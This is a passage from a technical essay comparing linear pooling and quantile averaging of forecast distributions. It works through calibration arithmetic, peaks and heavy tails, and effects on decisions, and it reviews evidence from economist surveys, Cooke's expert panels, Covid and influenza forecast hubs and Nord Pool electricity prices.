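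Kirkwood and colleagues rejected mixing for road temperatures for this reason. They had already learned a distribution of errors for each weather model, so adding the differences between models would have counted some of the same errors twice. They also had fewer forecasts for distant days and only one at the longest range, so the disagreement between models fell to zero where the real uncertainty was largest. With quantile averaging, 94.7% of the observed temperatures fell within the 95% intervals, although the intervals were somewhat too wide at the shortest ranges and too narrow at the longest. The researchers concede that mixing might represent extreme outcomes better.

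The theorem does not settle the choice, partly because a miscalibrated pool can still be a better forecast than any of its sources. In the three-source simulation, the linear pool had a better logarithmic score (the logarithm of the density at the outcome) than the best single source. Quantile averaging doesn't preserve calibration in general either. Krüger proves that it can be better calibrated than the linear pool but still fails a stricter test. That test requires outcomes to follow a given distribution across the cases where a source issues it.

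The more important limitation is that the theorem assumes calibrated sources. If the sources are overconfident, the linear pool's extra width can correct them, and Gneiting and Ranjan think this helps explain why the linear pool has done well in practice. Averaging the quantiles of distributions that are too narrow can produce a pool that is also too narrow, as Taylor and Meng point out, but it doesn't always. *CALQA* (2026) cites earlier work in which averaged quantiles were overconfident and other work in which averaged interval endpoints from the M4 forecasting competition were mostly too wide. Real sources can also have the wrong centre or shape, and Wu and Griffin note in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) that such errors can change over time.

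### How overconfident the sources must be

A short calculation shows how much overconfidence each rule can correct. For any outcome $y$,

$$\sum_i w_i (y - \mu_i)^2 = (y - \bar\mu)^2 + D.$$

The pooled mean's squared error is therefore lower than the sources' average squared error by $D$. Let $M$ be the sources' average squared error over many questions, and take $W$ and $D$ as averages over the same questions. If the pooled mean is right on average, its error variance is $M - D$. The linear pool has a variance of $W + D$, and the quantile average has a variance of $W$ if the sources have the same shape and variance.

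If the sources state their errors correctly, $M$ equals $W$, and quantile averaging is too wide by $D$ and the linear pool by $2D$. Krüger derives the same result for the linear pool. The excess is $2D$ because the linear pool adds $D$ to the stated variance, while averaging the means reduces the squared error by $D$. Quantile averaging has the right variance if the sources' squared errors exceed their stated variances by $D$, and the linear pool does if they exceed them by $2D$. If the squared errors are larger still, both pools are too narrow.

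In the first case, two honest sources have different information. The outcome is $Y = A_1 + A_2 + e$, where the three parts are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Source 1 observes only $A_1$ and source 2 only $A_2$, so source $i$ correctly gives a normal distribution with mean $A_i$ and variance 2. Both pools have mean $(A_1 + A_2)/2$, so the error is $(A_1 + A_2)/2 + e$, which has variance 1.5. The quantile average has variance 2. The linear pool adds the disagreement between the sources, $(A_1 - A_2)^2/4$, which is 0.5 on average, so its variance averages 2.5. The 90% interval contains about 94% of outcomes under quantile averaging and about 96% under the linear pool.

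Neither pool makes full use of the information here. Someone who knew both $A_1$ and $A_2$ would forecast their sum, with an error variance of only 1. Averaging the means halves each source's contribution, but the contributions should be added in full because the two sources have different information.

In a second example, four overconfident sources each state a variance of 0.25, but their means differ from the true value by independent biases with a variance of 4. Averaging the four biases reduces their variance to 1. The quantile average is still too narrow, because its variance is 0.25 and only 59% of outcomes fall within its 90% interval. The linear pool is too wide, with an average variance of 3.25, because it adds the expected disagreement of 3 to the stated variance.

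These sources are noisy copies in the sense of Howerton and colleagues, but quantile averaging still fails because four sources are too few for the noise to cancel out. With 16 sources, the error variance would fall to 0.25 and quantile averaging would be exactly calibrated. With only two, the error variance would be 2, and the linear pool's average variance of 2.25 would be nearly right. The choice of pooling method therefore depends on the number of sources as well as on why they disagree.

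### Errors that all the sources share

Suppose the four overconfident sources also have a common bias with a variance of 3, perhaps because they all rely on the same faulty data. This bias shifts all four distributions equally, so $W$, $D$ and the variances of both pools don't change. But averaging can't reduce a shared bias, so the pooled mean's error variance rises from 1 to 4. Both pools are now too narrow, and the 90% interval from quantile averaging contains only 32% of outcomes.

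The table compares all these cases. The last two columns give the expected CRPS (lower is better), assuming that all biases are normally distributed.

| Sources | Error variance of the pooled mean | Variance, quantile averaging | Average variance, linear pool | CRPS, quantile averaging | CRPS, linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 with different information | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 2 with independent biases | 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
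| 4 with independent biases | 1 | 0.25 | 3.25 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 16 with independent biases | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| 4 with independent and shared biases | 4 | 0.25 | 3.25 | 1.36 | 1.21 |

With two biased sources, the linear pool has nearly the right variance but no advantage in CRPS, because most of its probability lies in two narrow peaks around the sources' means. It does better only in the last row, where the extra width it gets from the independent biases happens to make up for some of the shared bias.

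No rule that uses only the sources' distributions can detect a bias they all share, because the distributions would differ from one another in the same way without it. In one version of their experiment, Howerton and colleagues had all four epidemic models assume lasting immunity. The two pools then gave similar predictions of total cases, and neither could go above 1,000. If immunity wanes, the outbreak may cause nearly twice as many cases, but a reader couldn't tell that from the close agreement among the models or between the pools.

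Past outcomes can reveal a shared bias. Without them, someone has to estimate its size from outside knowledge, such as how often similar groups of models have all been wrong in the same direction, and widen the pooled distribution accordingly. Even with a correct estimate, the choice between quantile averaging and the linear pool still matters. In the last row, adding the missing variance of 3 gives 3.25 under quantile averaging and 6.25 under the linear pool, when the right value is 4.

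## Separate peaks and extreme outcomes

The variance of a pooled distribution doesn't show where its peaks are or how much probability lies far out in its tails. The two rules differ on both. For example, two equally weighted sources might give normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −2 and 2.

| | Source at −2 | Source at 2 | Linear pool | Quantile averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
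| Mean | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 1 | 2.24 | 1 |
| 5% point | −3.64 | 0.36 | −3.28 | −1.64 |
| Chance of a value below −3 | 15.9% | 0.00003% | 7.9% | 0.13% |
| Chance of a value from −1 to 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% | 68% |

The linear pool has peaks close to −2 and 2, and its density at 0 is 27% of its density at the peaks. Quantile averaging gives the standard normal distribution, whose only peak is at 0, where both sources put little probability. A value below −3 is 59 times as likely under the linear pool as under quantile averaging.

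The mean is a poor summary of the linear pool here, because 0 is one of the less likely values. A University of Toronto working paper, *What if expected outcomes are not the most likely outcomes?* (2024), asks why people don't use the most likely value in such cases. One difficulty is that it can be unstable. If the weights change from 49% and 51% to 51% and 49%, the higher peak switches sides, while the mean moves by only 0.08.

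### How far apart the sources must be

An equal-weight linear pool of two normal distributions with the same standard deviation has two peaks if and only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. Schilling, Watkins and Watkins trace this result to 1904 and give a short proof in *Is Human Height Bimodal?* (2002). A normal density curves downwards within one standard deviation of its mean and upwards beyond that. If the means are more than two standard deviations apart, the midpoint is more than one standard deviation from each. Both densities curve upwards there, so the pool has a dip. If the means are closer together, both densities curve downwards at the midpoint, and the pool has a single peak there.

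The dip deepens as the means move apart. It is less than 3% of the peak height when the means are 2.2 standard deviations apart, 36% when they are 3 apart, and 73% when they are 4 apart, as in the example.

Unequal weights raise the threshold. According to Schilling and colleagues, two sources with the same standard deviation must be 2.44 standard deviations apart if the weights are 60% and 40%, and 2.72 if they are 70% and 30%. When the standard deviations differ, the threshold is usually somewhat more than their sum. A and B from the earlier example have standard deviations of 1 and 2, and their threshold is 1.08 times the sum, or 3.24. Their means are 4 apart, so their linear pool also has two peaks.

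Once the sources are far apart, the weights matter much less. *The topography of multivariate normal mixtures* describes a way to find the range of weights that preserves both peaks. For the sources at −2 and 2, that range is about 1.3% to 98.7%.

A single peak in a linear pool is not evidence that the sources agree. For example, the combined heights of men and women have one peak, although textbooks often use them to illustrate a distribution with two. In US survey data on people in their twenties, the mean height is 69.3 inches for men and 64.1 for women, with standard deviations of 2.92 and 2.75. Schilling and colleagues calculate that the means would have to differ by about 6.1 inches to produce two peaks, but they differ by only 5.2.

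### Why quantile averaging puts its peak in the gap

The harmonic-mean formula for the quantile average's density explains where its peak falls. For any weights, it is

$$\frac{1}{f_{\text{avg}}\big(Q_{\text{avg}}(p)\big)} = \sum_i \frac{w_i}{f_i\big(Q_i(p)\big)}.$$

At the 50% level, the sources' quantiles are −2 and 2. Each source has its highest density, 0.40, at its own quantile, so the harmonic mean is also 0.40. Quantile averaging assigns this density to the average of the two positions, which is 0. At the 2.3% level, the quantiles are −4 and 0, and each source has a density of 0.054. The quantile average therefore has a density of only 0.054 at −2, where the first source peaks. Because the formula combines densities at the same level, the sources' densities at 0 do not affect the height of the peak at 0.

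When the densities at a level differ, their harmonic mean is closer to the smaller one. Cooke gives the example of 0.01 and 0.99, which have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of 0.0198. If one source has a very low density at some level, the quantile average will too, even if the other source's density there is high.

Quantile averaging can preserve two peaks if each source has both and the sources agree on the probability of each. If both sources give a 50% chance to values near −2 and a 50% chance to values near 2, the quantile average does too. But if one source gives the low values 30% and the other gives them 70%, quantile averaging averages a low value with a high one at every quantile level between 30% and 70%. It therefore puts 40% of the probability near 0, although both sources give such values almost no probability. The linear pool gives each group of values 50%.

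### One heavy-tailed source among several

Sources can also disagree about the extremes while agreeing about the centre. Fakoor and colleagues consider two sources, one with a thicker upper tail. Far enough out, the linear pool's density is a fixed share of the thicker-tailed source's density. The quantile average's density shrinks towards zero as a fraction of it, provided that the thicker-tailed density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upwards, as is true of normal densities. For example, B puts the chance of a value above 10 at about 1 in 740. The linear pool of A and B halves this to about 1 in 1,500, but quantile averaging reduces it to about 1 in 21 million.

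The result doesn't cover power-law tails, which fall off more slowly. Suppose one of $k$ equally weighted sources gives a probability of $x^{-a}$ to values above $x$, where $a$ is the tail exponent, and the other sources are certain that the value is 0. The linear pool divides the tail probability by the number of sources:

$$P_{\text{pool}}(X > x) = \frac{1}{k}\,x^{-a}.$$

Quantile averaging divides the heavy-tailed source's values by $k$ instead. The average exceeds $x$ only at levels where that source's own quantile exceeds $kx$, so

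$$P_{\text{avg}}(X > x) = (kx)^{-a} = k^{-a}\,x^{-a}.$$

When one of five sources is heavy-tailed, with a tail exponent of 2, the linear pool keeps one fifth of that source's tail probability and quantile averaging keeps one twenty-fifth. If the source gives a 1% chance of a loss above 10, the linear pool gives 0.2% and quantile averaging gives 0.04%. The loss with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being exceeded is 31.6 for the source, 14.1 for the linear pool and 6.3 for quantile averaging.

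The same fractions apply far out in the tail even when the other sources are uncertain, as long as their tails are much thinner. Nearly all of the averaged quantile then comes from the heavy-tailed source. Mohammed and Furman (2026), in *A tale of two allocations*, find the same concentration when they divide a total loss among risks with power-law tails that always reach the same probability level together. Each quantile of the total is then the sum of the risks' quantiles, just as a quantile average is the sum of the sources' weighted quantiles. If the four other sources give standard normal distributions, the heavy-tailed source supplies 72% of the quantile average's 1-in-1,000 loss and 98% of its 1-in-a-million loss.

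Quantile averaging discounts a heavy tail most when only one source has it. If three of the five sources had it, quantile averaging would keep 36% of the tail probability and the linear pool would keep 60%. If all five had it, both would keep the full tail probability. When only some sources have the heavy tail, the linear pool keeps more if the tail exponent is above 1, which is also the condition for the tail to have a finite mean.

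### What the difference does to decisions

The two pools have the same mean, so a user who chooses the option with the highest expected value will make the same choice under either rule, provided the benefit is proportional to the quantity on which the sources' distributions are averaged. The rules can lead to different choices if the user wants to avoid crossing a threshold or cares more about losses than about equal gains.

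Cautious users sometimes rank options by the lower-tail mean, which is the average of the worst given share of outcomes. For a share $\alpha$, for example 5%, it is

$$L_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha Q(p)\,dp.$$

The lower-tail mean is an average of quantiles, so quantile averaging gives exactly the weighted average of the sources' lower-tail means. The worst 5% of outcomes average −4.06 for the source at −2 and −0.06 for the source at 2, so they average −2.06 under quantile averaging.

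The linear pool's lower-tail mean is never higher than that of the quantile average. *On the Concavity of Expected Shortfall* (Tselishchev, 2019) proves this for losses, where the inequality is reversed. Taking the worst 5% from every source is one way to select 5% of the linear pool's probability, but the pool's worst 5% has the lowest mean of any such selection. In the example, the pool's worst 5% consists almost entirely of the worst 10% of outcomes from the source at −2, and its mean is −3.75.

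Suppose the user must choose between this option and a second one, for which both sources give a standard normal distribution. Quantile averaging produces the same distribution for both options, so no rule based on the pooled distribution can distinguish between them. Under the linear pool, the lower-tail mean is −3.75 for the first option and −2.06 for the second, so a cautious user will prefer the second.

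The linear pool can have a worse lower tail than every source. Suppose one source gives a 1% chance of −100 and a 99% chance of 0, while the other gives a 100% chance of −20. The worst 5% of outcomes average −20 under each source, and so also under quantile averaging. With equal weights, the linear pool's worst 5% consists of a 0.5% chance of −100 and a 4.5% chance of −20, which average −28. A user who rejects any option with a lower-tail mean below −25 would accept this one based on either source's forecast but reject it based on the linear pool.

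Tselishchev extends the inequality to any weighted combination of lower-tail means for different shares. Because the inequality holds for every share, a standard result on stochastic dominance implies that anyone who values each extra unit less than the one before will rate an option at least as highly under quantile averaging as under the linear pool. A cautious user who chooses quantile averaging is therefore choosing to take more risk whenever the sources disagree, and that choice needs the kind of justification discussed in the previous section.

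### When two peaks mean something

Two peaks are informative when each corresponds to a hypothesis that someone can state and check, such as lasting or waning immunity in the epidemic models described earlier. If a new model would have to assume one or the other, its forecast should fall near an existing peak. If a new source's forecast could just as easily fall in the gap, the peaks probably reflect only which sources happened to be available.

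A few sources that state their uncertainty too narrowly will often produce separate peaks by chance. In the earlier case of two sources with independent biases, each stated a standard deviation of 0.5, but its actual errors had a standard deviation of 2. Their linear pool would have two peaks 72% of the time, even though there are no rival hypotheses. If both sources stated the correct standard deviation of 2, this would fall to 16%. Anyone pooling such sources should therefore use their past errors to widen their distributions before interpreting the peaks. Poor calibration is common among experts. Of the 530 experts in the panels that Cooke studied, only 140 passed a conventional test of whether their stated quantiles fitted the true values.

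Random sampling and rounding can create peaks too. Schilling and colleagues reproduce a 1914 photograph of 175 students lined up by height, and the heights have two peaks although all the students were men. In another class, many students seem to have rounded their height up to six feet. A linear pool built from a few dozen random draws, or from forecasters who prefer round numbers, can have similar false peaks.

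A gap between the sources' forecasts doesn't show where the true value is. Cooke compares two expert panels, IQearn and puig-oil, in which some experts' 90% intervals didn't overlap. Quantile averaging was well calibrated in the first panel and extremely overconfident in the second. The results differed because of where the true values fell relative to the experts' intervals, which nobody could have known in advance. Taylor and Meng suggest that the best forecast may sometimes combine the centre of the linear pool with the tails of the quantile average, which is one reason to consider the intermediate rules discussed later.

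### Showing the forecasts unpooled

Some researchers, including Granger Morgan, whom Cooke cites, argue against combining experts' distributions unless a policy decision requires it. The alternative is to plot each source's CDF on one graph, or to plot only a p-box (probability box), the band between the lowest and highest CDF at each value. For the sources at −2 and 2, the p-box gives a range of almost zero to 16% for the chance of a value below −3. Both pools always lie inside the band.

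*More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems* (Sarma, Hedayati and Kay, 2025) tested how people use these displays. Participants decided whether to spend $1,000 on blankets for alpacas in Peru, knowing that a freezing night without blankets would cost $5,000. Sending blankets minimizes the expected cost when the chance of freezing is at least 20%. In the first experiment, 156 people saw either seven evenly spaced CDFs or the matching p-box. Both groups put about three quarters of the weight on the coldest forecast and one quarter on the warmest.

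In a second experiment with 142 people, 19 forecasts lay close together and one stood apart. Participants gave the cold end of the range a weight of 86% when the lone forecast was the warmest, but only 36% when it was the coldest, so many people largely ignored the only forecast of frost. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend p-boxes when the number of forecasts on each side shouldn't influence the decision, for example because several teams use the same model.

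Neither display led to especially good decisions. In the first experiment, the average participant sent blankets only when the chance of freezing reached about 31%, well above the optimal threshold of 20%. Participants also could not find out why the forecasts differed, which is the main thing a real user could learn from seeing them separately. The case for showing forecasts unpooled is strongest when the two pools would lead to different decisions and the user can investigate the disagreement before acting.

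Software that has to act without a person needs a fixed rule, but the rule doesn't have to pool the distributions. Software using the maximin rule calculates each action's expected result under every source and chooses the action whose worst expected result is best. Suppose seven agencies put the chance of freezing at 30%, 24%, 17%, 10%, 7%, 6% and 3%, and sending blankets costs $1,000 whether or not it freezes. Software using the linear pool would average the forecasts to 14% and not send blankets. Software using the maximin rule would send them, because the most pessimistic forecast implies an expected loss of $1,500 without them.

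## What expert panels and forecasting records show

Researchers have compared the two rules on real outcomes in economics, expert elicitation, epidemiology and electricity markets, mostly with equal weights. Quantile averaging did better for US inflation, national Covid deaths and about a third of expert panels. The linear pool did better for euro-area surveys, most expert panels, Covid deaths in US states, influenza and electricity prices. Many differences were small. The large ones arose where sources were badly overconfident or a few were far off.

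### Surveys of economists

The main evidence for quantile averaging comes from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. In this quarterly survey, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asks economists how likely US growth and inflation are to fall within each of several ranges. In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler turned these answers into CDFs and pooled the forecasts for the current calendar year. The linear pool was overconfident in some comparisons and underconfident in others, and quantile averaging outperformed it in both cases.

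Quantile averaging gives a narrower distribution than the linear pool, so it should do better when the linear pool is too wide. More surprisingly, it also did better when the linear pool was already too narrow. Lichtendahl and colleagues point to the shape of the averaged distribution as the reason. Shape also made up for poor width in the earlier case of two sources with independent biases, where quantile averaging was far too narrow but still had a slightly lower CRPS than the linear pool.

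Taylor and Meng repeated the comparison with forecasts up to the end of 2023 and added three series from a similar survey by the European Central Bank. About 30 economists typically answered the US survey and about 50 the European one. The table gives the average CRPS in percentage points.

| Series | Calendar years tested | Linear pool | Quantile averaging | Result for quantile averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
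| US inflation | 52 | 0.364 | 0.359 | 1.4% better |
| US growth | 39 | 0.380 | 0.381 | 0.2% worse |
| Euro-area growth | 22 | 0.804 | 0.814 | 1.3% worse |
| Euro-area inflation | 22 | 0.669 | 0.679 | 1.6% worse |
| Euro-area unemployment | 22 | 0.226 | 0.232 | 2.9% worse |

The largest gap in the table is 0.01 percentage points, which would hardly matter to anyone using the forecasts. The 88 quarters of European forecasts also contain only 22 separate outcomes per series, because economists forecast each calendar year four times. Taylor and Meng ran significance tests only on their much longer electricity data. In the surveys, quantile averaging had a slight advantage for US inflation and none for US growth. Its results were better in the tails than in the middle.

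Overconfidence may explain the European results. In *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments*, Diebold, Shin and Zhang looked for the best-scoring mixtures of euro-area inflation forecasts. From the Great Recession onward, those mixtures moved probability from the centre of the distribution to its tails, which corrected forecasts that were too narrow. The linear pool also widens the distribution whenever forecasters disagree.

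Busetti (2014), in *Quantile aggregation of density forecasts*, is more favourable to quantile averaging. In simulations, the choice of rule mattered most when the individual forecasts were biased, and quantile averaging was then better overall. It was particularly useful when the forecasts had very different centres. This fits the earlier calculations, in which independent biases partly cancelled out in the average. The 2017 published version tested forecasts of quarterly growth and inflation, and quantile averaging was again more accurate. However, Taylor and Meng note that Busetti weighted the forecasts by their logarithmic scores, so this was not a test of equal weights.

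### Forty-nine expert panels

Quantile averaging does much worse on expert panels. Cooke applied both rules to 49 panels held since 2006, on subjects such as ice sheets, tobacco and political violence. Besides the questions of real interest, the 530 experts answered 580 questions from their own fields whose true values the analysts knew. The average panel had 11 experts and 12 such questions.

Cooke's measure of calibration, called statistical accuracy, is the p-value of a test. If experts give their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, these divide the possible values into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. With $N$ questions, observed shares $s_j$ and expected shares $p_j$, the test statistic is

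$$2N \sum_{j=1}^{4} s_j \ln\frac{s_j}{p_j}.$$

The p-value is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds this number. A low value means a calibrated pool would rarely fit the true values this badly.

Cooke's second measure, informativeness, shows how concentrated a distribution is compared with a broad background distribution for the same question. The combined score multiplies the two measures.

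| | Linear pool | Quantile averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Panels rejected at the 5% level | 2 | 28 |
| Panels rejected at the 0.1% level | 1 | 15 |
| Mean statistical accuracy | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Mean informativeness | 0.49 | 1.03 |
| Mean combined score | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The test would reject a perfectly calibrated pool in two or three of the 49 panels by chance. It rejected the linear pool in two panels, which matches that rate, and quantile averaging in more than half. But the distributions from quantile averaging were about twice as informative. For comparison, a uniform distribution would have an informativeness of 0.49 if it covered 61% of the background range and 1.03 if it covered 36%.

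The mean combined scores are close, but the linear pool did better more often. In Cooke's table of results, it has the higher combined score in 33 panels and quantile averaging in 15, with one tie. Five panels account for about 60% of quantile averaging's total, including one on food and Brexit in which it scored 0.89 and the linear pool 0.03. Quantile averaging did far worse than the linear pool on puig-oil, the panel of six experts mentioned earlier, with a p-value of about 2 in 10 billion compared with 0.88.

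Averaging the experts' medians also gave worse point forecasts than taking the median of the linear pool. The average error was 1,472 times the true value, compared with 3.8 times for the pool's median. A few enormous misses dominate these averages. A single expert whose median is several orders of magnitude too high can cause such a miss, and averaging on a logarithmic scale would probably have prevented the worst of them. The geometric means of the errors, which are less sensitive to enormous misses, were 0.63 for the averaged medians and 0.43 for the pool's median.

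### Covid forecasts and the hub's changes of method

The Covid-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts of US deaths from academic, industry and government-affiliated teams, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published them. The hub also published a combined forecast, which at first averaged the teams' quantiles with equal weights. In mid-July 2020 the hub switched to the median of the teams' values at each probability level, and after mid-November 2021 it used a weighted average of quantiles.

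None of these methods was the linear pool, but that is weak evidence against it, because the teams submitted only quantiles, which are easier to average than to mix. *Post-processing and weighted combination of infectious disease nowcasts* gives this reason for averaging quantiles in a later project on nowcasts, which are estimates of current case numbers made before all the reports have arrived.

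Taylor and Meng made the missing comparison using the hub's forecasts of weekly deaths for the whole country, the 50 states and the District of Columbia, one to four weeks ahead. Their test covered 74 weekly forecast dates up to January 2022. They included only teams that had passed the hub's screening for unrealistic forecasts, and scored each pool by its average quantile score over the 23 levels.

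Quantile averaging was 5.5% better than the linear pool for the national total. For the states, it was 8.6% worse in the third with the most deaths, 2.2% worse in the middle third and 4.9% worse in the third with the fewest. Over all 52 series it was 5.0% worse. These percentages average the ratios of the scores, so that large states don't dominate. In the states with the most deaths, the gap in raw scores was larger, at 16% (80.1 deaths for quantile averaging against 69.2 for the linear pool), which suggests that quantile averaging did very badly in a few of them.

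Outlying teams are a likely cause. Suppose nine of ten teams are certain of the correct number of deaths and the tenth is certain of a number that is 1,000 too high. Quantile averaging then puts all its probability on a number that is 100 too high, so its CRPS is 100. The linear pool puts 90% of its probability on the correct number, so its CDF is wrong by 0.1 over a range of 1,000 deaths and its CRPS is $0.1^2 \times 1{,}000 = 10$. In general, if one of $k$ such sources is wrong by $d$ and the rest are correct, the CRPS is $d/k$ for quantile averaging and $d/k^2$ for the linear pool.

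The advantage reverses when errors fall evenly on both sides and cancel out in the average. Taylor and Meng's other results support the idea that outliers caused the gap. When they removed the teams with the highest and lowest means before averaging quantiles, the shortfall against the linear pool shrank from 5.0% to 1.2%. The median of the teams' values, which ignores how far away an outlier is, scored 1.9% better than the linear pool. In these data, the hub's July 2020 switch to the median therefore improved on equal-weight quantile averaging, although the median was slightly worse for the national total, perhaps because the states' errors partly cancelled out there.

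Outliers do not always hurt quantile averaging so much. Howerton and colleagues added the outlying fifth model to their simulated outbreaks and tested each rule with and without the extreme values. Quantile averaging, with or without them, had the best score on 59% of outcomes for the number of cases in the worst week. For total cases, the linear pool, with or without them, did best on 70%.

### Influenza and longer-range projections

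*Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (Shandross, Howerton and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent comparison and one of the clearest. It pooled forecasts from FluSight, the CDC's influenza forecasting challenge, for the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons. The forecasts came from 42 models and predicted hospital admissions one to four weeks ahead, across 53 weekly forecast dates and 54 locations. The main measure was the weighted interval score, which approximates the CRPS and penalizes both wide intervals and outcomes that fall outside them. The scores below exclude the national total, and the baseline is a simple forecast included for comparison.

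| | Weighted interval score | Outcomes inside 50% intervals | Outcomes inside 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 34.4 | 57% | 96% |
| Median of quantiles | 37.7 | 48% | 81% |
| Quantile averaging | 39.5 | 46% | 78% |
| Baseline | 47.1 | 50% | 78% |

The linear pool improved on the baseline score by 27%, and quantile averaging improved on it by 16%. The linear pool's median was also closer to the outcome, with an average error of 52.4 admissions compared with 54.6 for quantile averaging. The two medians differ when some models predict far more admissions than the rest. In December 2022, just after the peak in California, quantile averaging predicted that admissions would keep rising over the next four weeks, and more steeply than the other rules predicted.

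Based on the coverage figures, the 95% intervals from quantile averaging should have been 1.6 times as wide and the 50% intervals 1.1 times as wide, assuming forecast errors were normally distributed around the pool's median. Its forecasts were therefore nearly wide enough for ordinary weeks but much too narrow for the worst ones. The linear pool's 95% intervals were about the right width, but its 50% intervals were nearly a fifth too wide. A hospital planning for an ordinary week could reasonably prefer a different rule from one planning for the worst week in twenty.

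Most of the linear pool's advantage came from the second season, which had an unusually timed and very large peak. In the milder first season, averaging quantiles or taking their median was more reliable. Shandross and colleagues say that wide intervals would probably be a disadvantage in calmer conditions and that researchers need to test more seasons. The data include thousands of forecasts, but these are not independent tests, because influenza rises and falls in many states at the same time.

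Longer-range projections seem to favour some form of the linear pool. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asked teams to project cases, hospitalizations and deaths months ahead under assumptions about factors such as vaccination. *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty*, the hub's evaluation, compares an ordinary linear pool, a trimmed linear pool that drops the two outermost values, and the median of the teams' quantiles. Shandross and colleagues report that the trimmed linear pool did best, because models tend to be more overconfident at this range. They add that an ordinary linear pool usually gives intervals that are too wide in short-term forecasting, though the 95% intervals in their own influenza results are an exception.

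### Electricity prices

Taylor and Meng's third dataset, hourly prices from the European electricity market Nord Pool, is long enough for significance tests. They treated each hour of the day as a separate series and tested day-ahead forecasts over four years. The forecasts came from four statistical methods, ranging from a simple record of the last 28 days' prices to a model that also forecast changes in volatility.

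Quantile averaging was 2.6% worse than the linear pool with two methods, 1.4% worse with three and 1.2% worse with all four. In the test with three methods, the linear pool was significantly better for 7 of the 24 hours and quantile averaging for none.

The simple 28-day record probably accounts for much of the gap. Its CRPS was 2.67 euros per megawatt-hour, compared with 1.82 for the second method. With equal weights on these two methods, the linear pool scored 1.87 and quantile averaging 1.92, both worse than the second method alone. When Taylor and Meng gave less weight to methods with poor past scores, the difference between the two pooling rules fell below 1%, and with three methods quantile averaging scored slightly better.

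Other studies of electricity prices disagree with one another. Taylor and Meng cite two, from 2019 and 2020, in which the linear pool was more accurate, and one from 2021 in which the linear pool was too wide and quantile averaging did better. In a 2018 study of wave heights, the two rules were about equally accurate. So the subject area, such as energy or economics, doesn't determine which rule will work better.

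### Why the results conflict

Overconfidence in the sources explains more of the pattern than anything else. As calculated earlier, the linear pool can correct about twice as much overconfidence as quantile averaging can. In Cooke's panels, only about a quarter of the experts passed the calibration test individually, so the pool needed a lot of extra width. The influenza models' forecasts were also too narrow in the most important weeks.

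Quantile averaging, which leaves out the disagreement term, should work better when sources state their uncertainty correctly. In *Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool*, Knüppel and Krüger (2021) removed that term from the linear pool and improved its results in simulations. Few of the records above seem to come from sources that state their uncertainty correctly.

The number of sources matters less than the earlier calculations might suggest. The European survey had about 50 forecasters, and the linear pool still did better on all three series. Cooke found almost no relation between the number of experts in a panel and the statistical accuracy of quantile averaging (a rank correlation of −0.09). For the largest panel, with 48 experts, the p-value was 0.25 under the linear pool but 0.0002 under quantile averaging. The number of sources probably matters less because economists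 and specialists read the same data and often make the same mistakes.

### How the choice of score affects the result

Cooke's test counts only how many true values fall in each range, so a value just above a pool's 95% point counts the same as one a thousand times higher. The CRPS measures how far the pool's distribution is from the true value, so a narrow pool that misses slightly is penalized only a little. Quantile averaging often produces narrow distributions near the right place, so it does better under the CRPS than under Cooke's test. Since no one has published CRPS results for the 49 panels, it is unclear how much of the disagreement with the economic surveys comes from the experts and how much from the measure.

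The combined score does not settle this. Informativeness differed between the two pools by a factor of two on average, while the p-values in some panels differed by a factor of a million or more, so no realistic gain in informativeness can make up for bad miscalibration. Putting calibration first is sensible for safety studies, but other users may accept more misses in return for narrower forecasts.

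Even the CRPS penalizes forecasts fairly lightly for missing extreme outcomes. Wu and Griffin note that it is less sensitive to the tails than the logarithmic score and recommend choosing a score that reflects how people will use the forecast. Suppose the two sources from the previous section, with means of −2 and 2 and standard deviations of 1, are pooled and the outcome is −3.5. The CRPS is 2.94 under quantile averaging, 31% higher than the 2.25 under the linear pool. The density at the outcome, which alone determines the logarithmic score, is 74 times as high under the linear pool. A comparison that uses only the CRPS is therefore a poor guide for a user who worries about rare disasters.

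### What questions with known answers can show

An analyst can measure experts' overconfidence immediately by testing them on questions with known answers, even when the question of interest concerns the next century. The result applies to that question only if the experts are about as overconfident on it as on the test questions. That is plausible when the test questions come from the same field and are equally hard, but the test cannot confirm it.

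The test also has little power with only a dozen questions. Suppose four of ten true values fall outside a pool's 90% intervals, two on each side, when only one should. If the medians split the other six evenly, the p-value is 0.10, and the test doesn't reject the pool. With 20 questions and the same proportions, the p-value would be 0.006. The linear pool's 47 passes are therefore weak evidence that it was well calibrated. Its mean p-value was 0.31, while a calibrated pool's would be roughly 0.5.

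The test's low power makes the 28 rejections of quantile averaging stronger evidence, since the test detects only severe miscalibration in panels of this size. Many of the p-values may still be too low, because the test treats the questions as independent and experts in one field can make related errors on several of them. But both pools used the same experts' answers to the same questions, so this problem cannot explain why quantile averaging was rejected 14 times as often.

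The results describe panels in general and are a poor guide to any single panel. Cooke looked for features that would predict, before the true values were known, when quantile averaging would fail. The best predictor was the informativeness of the panel's most confident expert, but its rank correlation with statistical accuracy was only −0.25. An analyst with a new panel must therefore either use test questions for that panel or rely on the general record, which favours the linear pool.

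### What each side replies

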